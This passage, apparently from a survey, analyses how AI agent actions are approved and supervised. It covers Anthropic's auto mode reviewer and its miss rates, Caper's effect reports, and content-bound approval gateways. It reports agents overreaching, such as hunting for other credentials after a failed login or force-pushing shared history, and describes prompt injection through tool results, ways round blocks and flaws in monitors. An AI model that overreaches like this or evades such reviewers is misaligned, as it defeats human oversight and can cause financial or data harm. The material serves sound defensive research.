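The evidence for having people both edit the plan and supervise its execution is modest. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could do both got correct results in 56% of cases, compared with 54% when the agent did everything alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Supervising the execution did help with the trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people with the original plan, though most of them still did not correct the wrong itinerary.

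Their study did not let participants revise the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction then could not add a step. He and colleagues recommend letting people correct the plan and the actions together, which raises the question of whether an edited plan needs fresh approval. They also suggest showing the predicted tool call beside each step during planning. In the currency task, the user would then have seen one transaction where they expected two. In the invoice task, the preview could include the account number only if the agent had already read the invoice.

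### Where to place checks during a task

A system could pause at a few chosen points, instead of asking for one approval at the start or prompting for every action. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model to choose those points. Their eight participants usually dealt with errors by checking whether the result was right, searching the history for the first mistake, telling the agent how to correct it, and then waiting while it redid the work from there.

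Every check takes time, but a long gap between checks means more steps to search and more work to redo. The model looks for the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish is then:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) · [*D*(*m*) + *f* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time the check takes, and *P* is the probability that the agent has performed every step since *i* correctly. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. The sum covers every step *m* at which the first mistake could have happened, and *Q*(*m*) is the probability that it happened there. In that case the user spends *D*(*m*) searching for the mistake and *f* explaining the correction, the agent spends *R*(*m*) redoing the steps, and the task continues from the last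 correct step, *m* − 1. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each step.

The schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In one simulated task of 16 steps, the model's schedule had a check after almost every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. When some steps were less reliable, the schedule had more checks around them.

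Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. On average they finished in 229 seconds with intermediate checks and in 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

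Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% if the agent went wrong early and about 2% if it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% if it went wrong late. This gives some indirect support to reviewing a plan before anything runs, since a misunderstood goal is a mistake made at the start. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding such a review but did not test one.

Users would probably save less time in practice, because every run in the timing comparison contained a mistake. Additional checks only take up time in a run without one, and at the assumed error rates roughly a third of runs would have had no mistake. The exact placement of checks may also matter less than their number. In simulations, the model's schedules were only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency.

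For the invoice agent, the larger difficulty is that the model accounts only for time. It treats a mistaken payment like a wrong item in a shopping cart, which the agent can redo in a few seconds. Its checks also come after the steps they cover, when the money has already left the account. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and propose that future versions account for money and risk as well, with mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Without that change, more accurate agents would get less supervision even where a single mistake is very expensive. When the researchers raised the success rate to 99% per step, the schedule for the 16-step task shrank to one check at the end.

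## The case for an automated reviewer

Most of an agent's tool calls are harmless, including most of those that people have to approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Supporters of an automated reviewer argue that if the answer is nearly always yes, a model can give it, and people can focus on the few decisions that need them.

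A model can also keep reviewing for as long as the agent keeps working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, argues that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people's block rate fell over the course of a session, while the automated reviewer's stayed the same.

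Supporters also point out that many users turn approval prompts off. A sandbox is safer, but someone has to reconfigure it whenever the agent needs a new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that launched its reviewer, presents the reviewer as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. The argument is strongest for users who would otherwise approve actions without reading them, and much weaker for careful people with time to look.

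### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design in detail. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch two problems seen in its internal testing. One is overreach, such as when an agent that failed to log in to a service started searching the machine for other credentials. The other is honest mistakes, such as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for one used only for testing.

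A tool call goes through up to four steps:

1. The harness applies the user's standing rules, which settle some calls before any model reviews them.
2. The harness allows most calls that only read, and most edits to files in the working folder. The user can inspect those edits later and undo them.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers yes or no to blocking the call, without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
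4. If the filter says yes, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides.

Most calls pass the filter, so Anthropic pays for the slower reasoning only on the remainder.

The reviewer works from a list of actions to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal data outside or turning off logging. It then considers a short list of exceptions and what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic has since added a category of data leaks that the reviewer should never approve. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

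The invoice agent's payment would normally go to the fast filter. If the company had written an ask rule for payments, the user would get a prompt instead and the reviewer would not be involved.

### What the reviewer is shown

In the March design, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed all the agent's prose and tool results.

The automated reviewer does not see the agent's own words, because they might persuade it to approve an action it should block. For example, an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and the reviewer might accept this. Tool results are also withheld, because hostile instructions usually enter through them. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address, the reviewer never receives the file, but it can still recognise that the agent is about to send passwords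 to an address the user never mentioned. A separate scanner checks tool results for such instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on examples of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

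The reviewer now runs on a newer model. According to Anthropic's documentation, it now also reads the project's file of standing instructions and is told whether there is unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

Anthropic acknowledges that under this arrangement the reviewer often can't tell where a value came from. In the invoice task, it would have the user's request and a payment call with an account number, but not the invoice. It couldn't tell whether the account was the vendor's real one or came from a planted sentence about changed bank details. If it refused to let the agent pay any account the user hadn't named, it would block the correct payment too.

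The reviewer considers restrictions the user states in conversation, so an instruction like "summary totals only" should count against an email with the full invoices attached. But the harness doesn't save the restriction as a rule, so the reviewer has to find it in the transcript at each check. In a long session, the harness may condense older messages and lose it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

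### What happens after a block

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the work. The user sees a notification and can approve the action by hand from a list of recent denials. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness prompts the user about the next action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. When a script ran Claude Code with no user present, the March version ended the process on reaching either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action.

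Auto mode passes rather few of the hard cases to a person, whereas supporters describe a model that clears the routine cases and passes on the hard ones. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, and the agent would have worked around many of those without asking anyone. Decisions reliably reach a person only when somebody has already written an ask rule for them. Passing on the hard cases does not ensure that overreach is stopped either, since participants in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the overreach that a model had referred to them.

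### How often it is wrong

An automated reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. A stricter reviewer lets fewer dangerous actions through but blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic's March article reports both, on three sets of actions:

| | Real actions from employees' sessions (10,000) | Real overreach (52) | Invented data leaks (1,000) |
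|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | False positives | False negatives | False negatives |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one the filter missed. It therefore sharply reduces false positives but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this because the filter alone would have blocked about one harmless action in twelve. With both stages, the figure is about one in 250, and an agent whose action is wrongly blocked usually just has to try again.

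The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one action, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the next similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every version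 it tried did more harm than good.

*Ajar* (2026), an outside study of agent defences, found the same deference to the user. Auto mode blocked only some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, the text that sets up the agent, but it allowed every call the researchers tried when the instruction was in the user's message.

Newer figures don't replace the 17% miss rate for overreach. Anthropic's statement that auto mode catches about 83% of overreach is the same result expressed as a catch rate. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but those were chosen to be clearly dangerous, whereas overreach is hard to detect because the reviewer must work out whether the user agreed to the action. Tests designed to make the reviewer fail have produced miss rates from 7%, in work Anthropic commissioned, to 81%, in an independent test described in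 Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, because error rates on collected examples don't show how much harm people suffer in ordinary use. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

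Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of auto mode, but the comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was still optional, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced or worked on different things. They may also have used it for longer tasks with more opportunities for harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

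Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If a dangerous attempt gets a session flagged even when the reviewer blocks it, the blocked attempts would add many harmless sessions to auto mode's total and lower its percentage. Anthropic doesn't explain how the flagging worked or how many sessions it graded. The result makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than ordinary manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

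### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already set a different default. It remained optional at that point for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic says a later version made it the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally.

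On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it would notify Enterprise administrators before changing the default for them. This extends the reviewer well beyond programming. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that office workers shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands, which is a good reason not to rely on their approval. But the published error rates come from Claude Code, and Anthropic says its August data applies only to that product. Those rates don't measure how often the reviewer would miss a wrong payment or an email to the wrong person.

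### Showing the reviewer a command's effects

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can't always tell what the command will do, and better judgement can't fix that. For example, programmers often run "make clean", which carries out whatever steps the project's build file lists under that name. The same command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running the command first and deciding afterwards. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

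1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the enclosed environment in which the agent works, with network access turned off.
2. It runs the command there, records what the command does, and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into an effects report, which lists changed files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and any reading of passwords or similar secrets. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
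4. A model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fall within the task.
5. If it allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, leaving the tables intact.

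Wu and colleagues tested the systems on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 programming requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively. YoloFS-Ext, which they built by extending an existing set, has 102 tasks in which a tool named in the request secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
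|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's reviewer | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because both systems ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and reviewer models. In an experiment without the report, the same reviewer allowed harm in only 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks, but it did so by blocking 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The reviewer could separate dangerous commands from harmless ones only when it had the observed effects.

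These figures are weaker evidence about auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model and used an agent from another company. Each system also attempted each task only once. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring, but Caper had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring too.

With the report, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it. Caper's main limit is that it can reverse only what happens inside the container. It could stop a script from deleting the invoice folder, but it can't rehearse a bank payment and then roll it back. It also covers only shell commands, and a program that recognises the test environment could behave well there and do its damage later.

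### Objections

Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Outsiders can't easily check its claims, because Anthropic hasn't released the reviewer's source code. *Ajar* had to measure the reviewer inside Claude Code, and could score only the calls that the agent actually made.

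Anthropic can reply that it published the 17% miss rate itself and called it the honest number. It also conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It later claimed that auto mode equalled or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but that claim concerned the average user clicking through prompts. The two statements are compatible, and the one from March is more relevant to a company whose reviewers are careful.

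Another objection is that an automated reviewer makes it unclear who is responsible for an action. In Claude Code, a user who turns off all permission checks must first accept responsibility for what the agent does, and the program closes if they decline. A user who starts in auto mode by default instead sees a notice with a link to the documentation. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, a practitioner's account, Vonk (2026) points out that when he turned the mode on himself in June, any mistake was his, whereas a default also applies to people who never thought about it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists accountability for the agent's actions among six questions an organisation should settle when adopting such tools.

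An organisation can answer that question by naming the administrator who chose the mode and wrote the rules. That person can reasonably answer for the policy, but can't explain why the agent made a particular payment, because no one at the company decided on it. A user who had clicked "allow" without seeing the account number couldn't explain the payment either.

Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes production changes, so it disagrees with supporters of per-action approval mainly about how the harness should identify the most serious actions. AWS wants fixed logic to identify them, while Anthropic's auto mode leaves the judgement to a language model unless someone has written a rule. A user who follows Anthropic's advice therefore has to know which actions are serious and write ask rules for them before the agent starts.

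Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, responded the day after the August announcement. He was convinced that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a normal-looking setup command that installs a malicious package, a problem much like the one Caper addresses.

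Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if something triggered them wrongly. Anthropic similarly argues in its article on containment that a reviewer that sometimes errs can't be the only protection. For the invoice agent, the company could issue a bank credential that allows payments only to known suppliers, up to a fixed amount. The bank would then refuse a payment to a stranger's account even if the reviewer missed it.

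## The case for tying an approval to exact content

The first three views differ over who should review an action and when. The fourth adds a condition that applies whoever the reviewer is. A content-bound approval is valid only for the exact content the reviewer approved, so it can't be used to release a payment of a different amount or to a different account.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions that an approval must meet to protect an action. Someone who has taken over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A "reply yes to continue" message in the agent's chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write in that chat can answer it. A one-time code on the user's phone may fail the second, because the code doesn't identify the action it approves. A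 user who enters it for one payment may release a different one.

### The payment rule behind the idea

The second condition comes from banking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. The payment provider, usually a bank, must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code.

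The bank may accept each code only once, and its security measures must prevent anyone from forging a code or working out a new one from an old one. They must also protect the information on the payer's screen. Breaking one element of the login, such as the password, must not weaken the others, such as the phone. The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), does not require a particular technology, so a code can be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof.

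The link covers less than a full tool call; it leaves out the invoice number, for example. For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the specified payees. Under that wording, the code would still be valid if 500 euros moved from one listed supplier to another. Anyone who adapts the rule to agents has to decide which fields the link should cover.

The regulation also allows something like standing rules. A bank may skip the full procedure for payees on a customer's trusted list, or for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. But the customer must complete the procedure to create the list or start the series, which is stricter than clicking "always allow" on a prompt.

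The planned successor to the 2018 regulation is a new Payment Services Regulation, and the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the link to a specific amount and payee. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. The 2018 regulation governs until then.

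*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes these banking procedures as the closest earlier practice to its own design for agents. A bank customer deals directly with a trusted app, but an agent preparing a payment stands between the user and the bank, and an attacker may have manipulated it.

### From a payment call to a digest

Suppose the agent requests the payment for invoice 4711. The harness, or a separate gateway that does this part of its job, first writes the call in canonical form:

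`{"account":"A-3021","amount":1240,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4711","payee":"vendor A","tool":"pay"}`

The same call could arrive with its fields in another order, with extra spaces, or with the amount written as 1240.00. The canonical form standardises the field order, spacing and number format, so equal calls always produce the same text. Several designs use a published standard for this, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.

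Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and found that it writes decimal numbers in the format of the programming language Python instead of the one the standard requires. For three of five sample numbers, a checking program written in another language would have computed a different digest. This failure is safe because the program would reject a valid approval rather than accept a wrong one, but it would still stop legitimate work.

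Next, the harness computes the digest with a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit value. Changing a single character of the text changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest. The harness shows the user the content of the call and, if the user agrees, stores an approval with the digest *h*, a unique number *n* and an expiry time *e*.

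When the agent later asks to run a call *q*′ at time *t*, the harness runs it only if:

*H*(*C*(*q*′)) = *h*  and  *n* ∉ *U*  and  *t* < *e*

Here *C* puts the call in canonical form, *H* is the hash function, and *U* is the set of approvals that the harness has already used. If the user's device signed the approval, the harness also checks that the signature is valid for *h* and *n*.

Suppose the new call names account B-8846 instead of A-3021. The canonical text differs in one field, so *H*(*C*(*q*′)) no longer equals *h*, and the harness rejects the call. The check does not depend on which account is correct or why the number changed.

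| What the agent requests after the approval | Digest matches | Unused | In time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| The same payment with its fields in another order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| The same amount to another account | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| The approved payment a second time | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| The approved payment after the deadline | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

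To ensure that an approval is used only once, the harness has to check it and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check before the approval is marked as used. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which each approval gives one right to execute, however often a program presents it, so a retry or a competing process cannot use that right again. The system also ties the approval to the state of the task and the version of the plan.

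A digest isn't necessary. *Agenra* (2026), which proposes a language for writing agent permissions, includes a version that compares the approved call with the later one field by field. A gateway can also keep the approved call and run its own copy, so nothing the agent sends later affects what runs. A digest is convenient because it is short enough for a phone to sign and for another party to check later.

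The simplest systems record the approval in a store that the agent can't write to. Others have the user sign the digest with a passkey, a private key on the user's device that typically needs a fingerprint or PIN. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lets a person sign either one specific action or a "mandate", a standing rule that sets out what an agent may do, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends. Changing the mandate's text invalidates the signature. Each later action carries separate markers for whether the agent acted within its mandate and whether a person approved that particular action. A log with these markers would distinguish a payment made under a general rule from one the user had seen.

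### Why the agent must not hold the credential

None of this helps if the agent can pay without going through the check. An agent that can read the company's banking key can send the order itself, whatever the user decides. Yu and colleagues call this common arrangement "authorization by exposure", because it enables an action by placing a reusable secret where the agent runs. It also makes a brief failure last longer, because a planted instruction that misleads the agent only once may let an attacker steal a key that works until somebody revokes it.

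Yu and colleagues' protocol splits the work among three parties. The agent proposes an operation, the user approves its digest, and a custodian, separate software that holds the credential, performs that one operation and returns only the result. The agent never gains what they call reusable authority, the ability to cause more than one operation. An attacker who takes over the agent can still propose a bad payment but can't make it without the user's approval.

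Yu and colleagues compared their protocol with ten existing arrangements and found two partial solutions. Credential stores and proxies keep secrets away from the agent to varying degrees, but don't tie each use of a secret to an operation the user approved. Delegation protocols record and limit what the user authorised the agent to do, but leave the agent with access to a reusable credential. The researchers based their ratings on public documentation and their own strict definitions, so the ratings aren't a ranking of the products' general security.

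In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain why agents make this problem worse. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a software project usually also held the login that merged it. Now an agent may hold that login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without them. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, programming agents such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run shell commands with the user's credentials within reach.

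Credential confinement means keeping the credential outside the agent's reach. A company can create a short-lived credential for each approved action and give it only to the component that executes the action. The network can block the agent from contacting the bank except through a proxy that checks approvals. The operating system can also hide the credential from the agent's tools and leave them a single channel for requesting the action. A company can combine these methods, provided no other route to the bank remains.

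Bindschaedler and colleagues make a related point: "Logs are not commit predicates". A commit predicate is a condition that software tests just before it performs an action. A log entry reading "Alice approved" identifies neither the version she saw nor the policy in force at the time. Even a complete entry has no effect on the payment unless the component holding the credential checks it first. Otherwise, the entry may help an auditor later, but only after the money has been sent.

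### Guarded Commits and its four conditions

The Guarded Commits design turns each approval into a record that software can test. The records go into an append-only ledger, a log that programs can add to but not alter. A separate component, the adapter, is the only one that holds the credential for the final action. Before it acts, it tests four conditions:

1. The steps that led to the action passed through the approval that the policy requires for that route. An approval on another route doesn't count.
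2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the policy, and with the same earlier ledger entries, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The content the adapter is about to use has the digest in the approval record. If the reviewer edited the content, the record holds digests of the original, the edit and the result.
4. If the decision came from an automatic rule or an earlier approval, it meets extra tests, and reuse of an earlier approval has its own new record.

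If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action.

The first condition requires more than a matching digest. Suppose the invoice company lets the bookkeeper approve payments to known suppliers but requires the finance director's approval for new ones. If the agent processes an invoice from a new supplier, the bookkeeper's approval is not enough, even if its digest is correct. The adapter can detect this because it uses trusted software's record of the steps and never relies on the language model's account of them.

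The design must also handle an action that fails halfway. If the bank doesn't respond, the harness may be unable to determine whether the payment went through. The Guarded Commits adapter retries with an identifier derived from the approval record, so the bank can recognise a repeated order. This prevents a double payment only if the bank supports such identifiers. *Agenra* is stricter and treats the approval as used even if the tool fails, which should mean the user has to approve a second attempt.

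Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their records on 271,035 traces from public datasets: 33,056 reviews of code written by agents, 236,532 Wikimedia translations and 1,447 reviews of writing suggestions. For all 252,386 traces that included the final content, they reconstructed that content and got a digest matching the recorded one. The other traces were translations with no final text in the dataset. Ordinary review data therefore contains enough information to build such records. The test doesn't establish whether the design prevents bad actions or improves decisions, because the reviewers didn't use it and it wasn't compared with a working approval system.

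The other checks are similarly limited. The software that tests the first condition made no mistakes on 999 plans, some with missing, unsuitable or incomplete approvals, but Bindschaedler and colleagues generated both the plans and the faults. None of the public data showed whether reviewers had the authority to approve, so the researchers invented a status for each trace to test that part.

One result suggests a practical benefit. The researchers simulated a rule that skipped human review of short, low-risk passages in the translations. It removed another 8.2% of reviews, but about 63% of the decisions it added differed from the human reviewer's. Because each record includes the rule behind the decision, the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to that rule. These differences were not necessarily errors, since a reviewer may have changed a sentence that was already acceptable.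 Still, a company that found a run of bad payments would want to know which rule had let them through.

### How Agent Step-Up works

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up as a reference design against which to measure others. They acknowledge that it combines existing ideas, including those in SUDP and Microsoft's toolkit. Its central part is a gateway on a separate computer, which holds the credentials and which every consequential action has to pass through. In the invoice task it would work as follows:

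1. The agent sends the payment call to the gateway and may add an explanation.
2. The gateway puts the call in canonical form, computes its digest and applies the company's policy, which may allow the call, refuse it or require approval.
3. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only an identifier.
4. The user opens a page from the gateway on their phone. The page shows the details of the stored call and labels the agent's explanation as untrusted.
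5. If the user agrees, their passkey signs a value computed from the call's digest, the identifier and a one-time number. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, so the gateway refuses a call with an unexpected extra field. The user can also allow similar calls for a limited time. In these calls, the amount can vary up to a cap and free text can vary within a length limit, but the recipient and the account must stay the same. The supplied policy requires fresh approval once a user's agents have performed five actions other than reading, or moved 200 dollars, within ten minutes. This stops an agent from avoiding the approval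 threshold by making many small payments.

In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues compared the Agent Step-Up gateway with an approval that covered a whole run or session. They tried four kinds of attack that occur after the user approves: changing the arguments, using an approval twice, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and changing which file a path leads to. All four succeeded every time against the broad approval and never against Agent Step-Up. They say they expected this because the design rules out such changes. The test is mainly evidence that their software works as they intended.

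The tests showed no measurable benefit from the phone. A trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer gave the same results as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of the option to allow similar calls. But no test involved an attacker who controlled that screen, which is the situation a separate device is meant for. The case for the phone therefore depends on reasoning about where an attacker could get in, and on the signed receipt, which other people can check.

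### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also analysed Agent Step-Up with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a security protocol for attacks. In their model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and can open any number of sessions. All 53 statements they tested gave the expected result. Not all of them were guarantees about Agent Step-Up, because some concerned six weaker designs and others were deliberately false, to confirm that Tamarin would find the expected attacks.

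The proof uses three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted details on the page and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- The page shows the same call that the passkey signs. A passkey signs a value without displaying it, so the user depends on the page for this.

Without any of the three assumptions, Tamarin proved that one approval can't cause two executions. With only the second assumption, it proved that the user's passkey signed the digest of the action that ran. The claim that matters most to the user, that they approved the action itself, needs all three. When the researchers removed any one, Tamarin found an attack.

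The first assumption is about how people behave, which a proof about software can't establish. The proof also applies only to a simplified model that leaves out expiry times and the free text in standing permissions. It makes a flaw in the basic protocol much less likely, but it doesn't cover the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of code, which could still contain mistakes.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

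Kodathala and colleagues also audited how approval works in ten agent runtimes, the software libraries that developers use to build and run agents. They ran nine with a scripted stand-in for the language model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behaviour, and inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

They could measure in eight runtimes whether an approval remained tied to the call:

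| Could the action change after approval? | Runtimes |
|---|---|
| No | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP Python SDK |
| Only by someone able to alter the saved session | Google ADK |
| Yes | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's approval hook (low severity) |

In the four runtimes in the last row, another program or another part of the same program could change an approved action before it ran. Agno's problem was already public, but Kodathala and colleagues found it still present in releases newer than those in the original report.

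Approvals were also not reliably limited to a single use. In five of the seven runtimes where this could be measured, an approval worked only once in normal operation but could take effect again after the system returned to an earlier saved state. In those runtimes, the approval had no unique number or expiry time of its own.

None of the seven runtimes tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could raise during a run. Tying an approval to exact content doesn't solve this, because a flood of requests can still lead the user to approve a bad one, which the gateway then carries out exactly as approved. Agent Step-Up allows one pending request per session and locks an agent out after three refusals. In simulations, these limits roughly halved the success of such floods.

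As far as Kodathala and colleagues could tell from the interfaces, none of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. They stored approvals as unsigned yes-or-no values, which anyone able to write to the saved state could presumably change. If an auditor asked whether the user had approved the payment to vendor A, the company could show the stored value but couldn't prove it was unaltered.

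The audit covers the standard approval feature in each library, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. It doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, because Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for those products but didn't run them. The researchers were also promoting their own design, and their results apply to particular versions of the libraries, which may have changed since. They did publish their tests, so others can repeat them.

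Kodathala and colleagues separately tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Microsoft's toolkit, and both resisted every attempt to make an approval cover a different action, so the audit doesn't show that binding is difficult. With Google's protocol, though, two payments that each fitted the budget could together exceed it unless the developer added up earlier payments.

### What binding can't do

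A content-bound approval doesn't protect against a harmful action that the user approves. If the agent copies false bank details from the invoice and the user approves the call, every check passes and the gateway pays that account. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their conditions don't establish that the reviewer, or the rule that replaced the reviewer, made the right decision.

Binding an approval to the exact content of a call does not necessarily cover everything the call sets off. A command like "make clean" has the same digest in every project, whatever it deletes there. A payment order states most of its consequences in its arguments, so binding suits payments much better than shell commands.

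Above all, every relevant action has to go through the gateway. *Agenra* includes a proof that each protected call had a matching, unused approval, but the proof assumes that no call can avoid the monitor and that only a trusted party can issue approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that credentials are confined, and leave whoever installs the system to ensure this. If the invoice agent can also open a browser in which the bookkeeper is still logged in to the bank, it can pay from there without the approval system detecting the payment.

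The policy can leave a similar gap. Two of the scripted attacks on Agent Step-Up succeeded under every form of approval, because the policy allowed those actions without approval. The gateway also becomes a more attractive target, since it holds the credentials that the agent used to hold. If an attacker takes it over, neither design's guarantees hold.

For the invented company, the simplest gateway may be the one its bank already runs. The agent could prepare payment orders but not release them. The bookkeeper would release each one in the bank's app, which has to show the amount and the payee unless an exemption applies. This would keep the release credential from the agent and tie each approval to a specific payment without any new software. It wouldn't cover the email to the auditor, because mail systems don't normally ask anyone to confirm the recipient and attachments on a separate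 device before sending a message.

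## Which changes should cancel an approval

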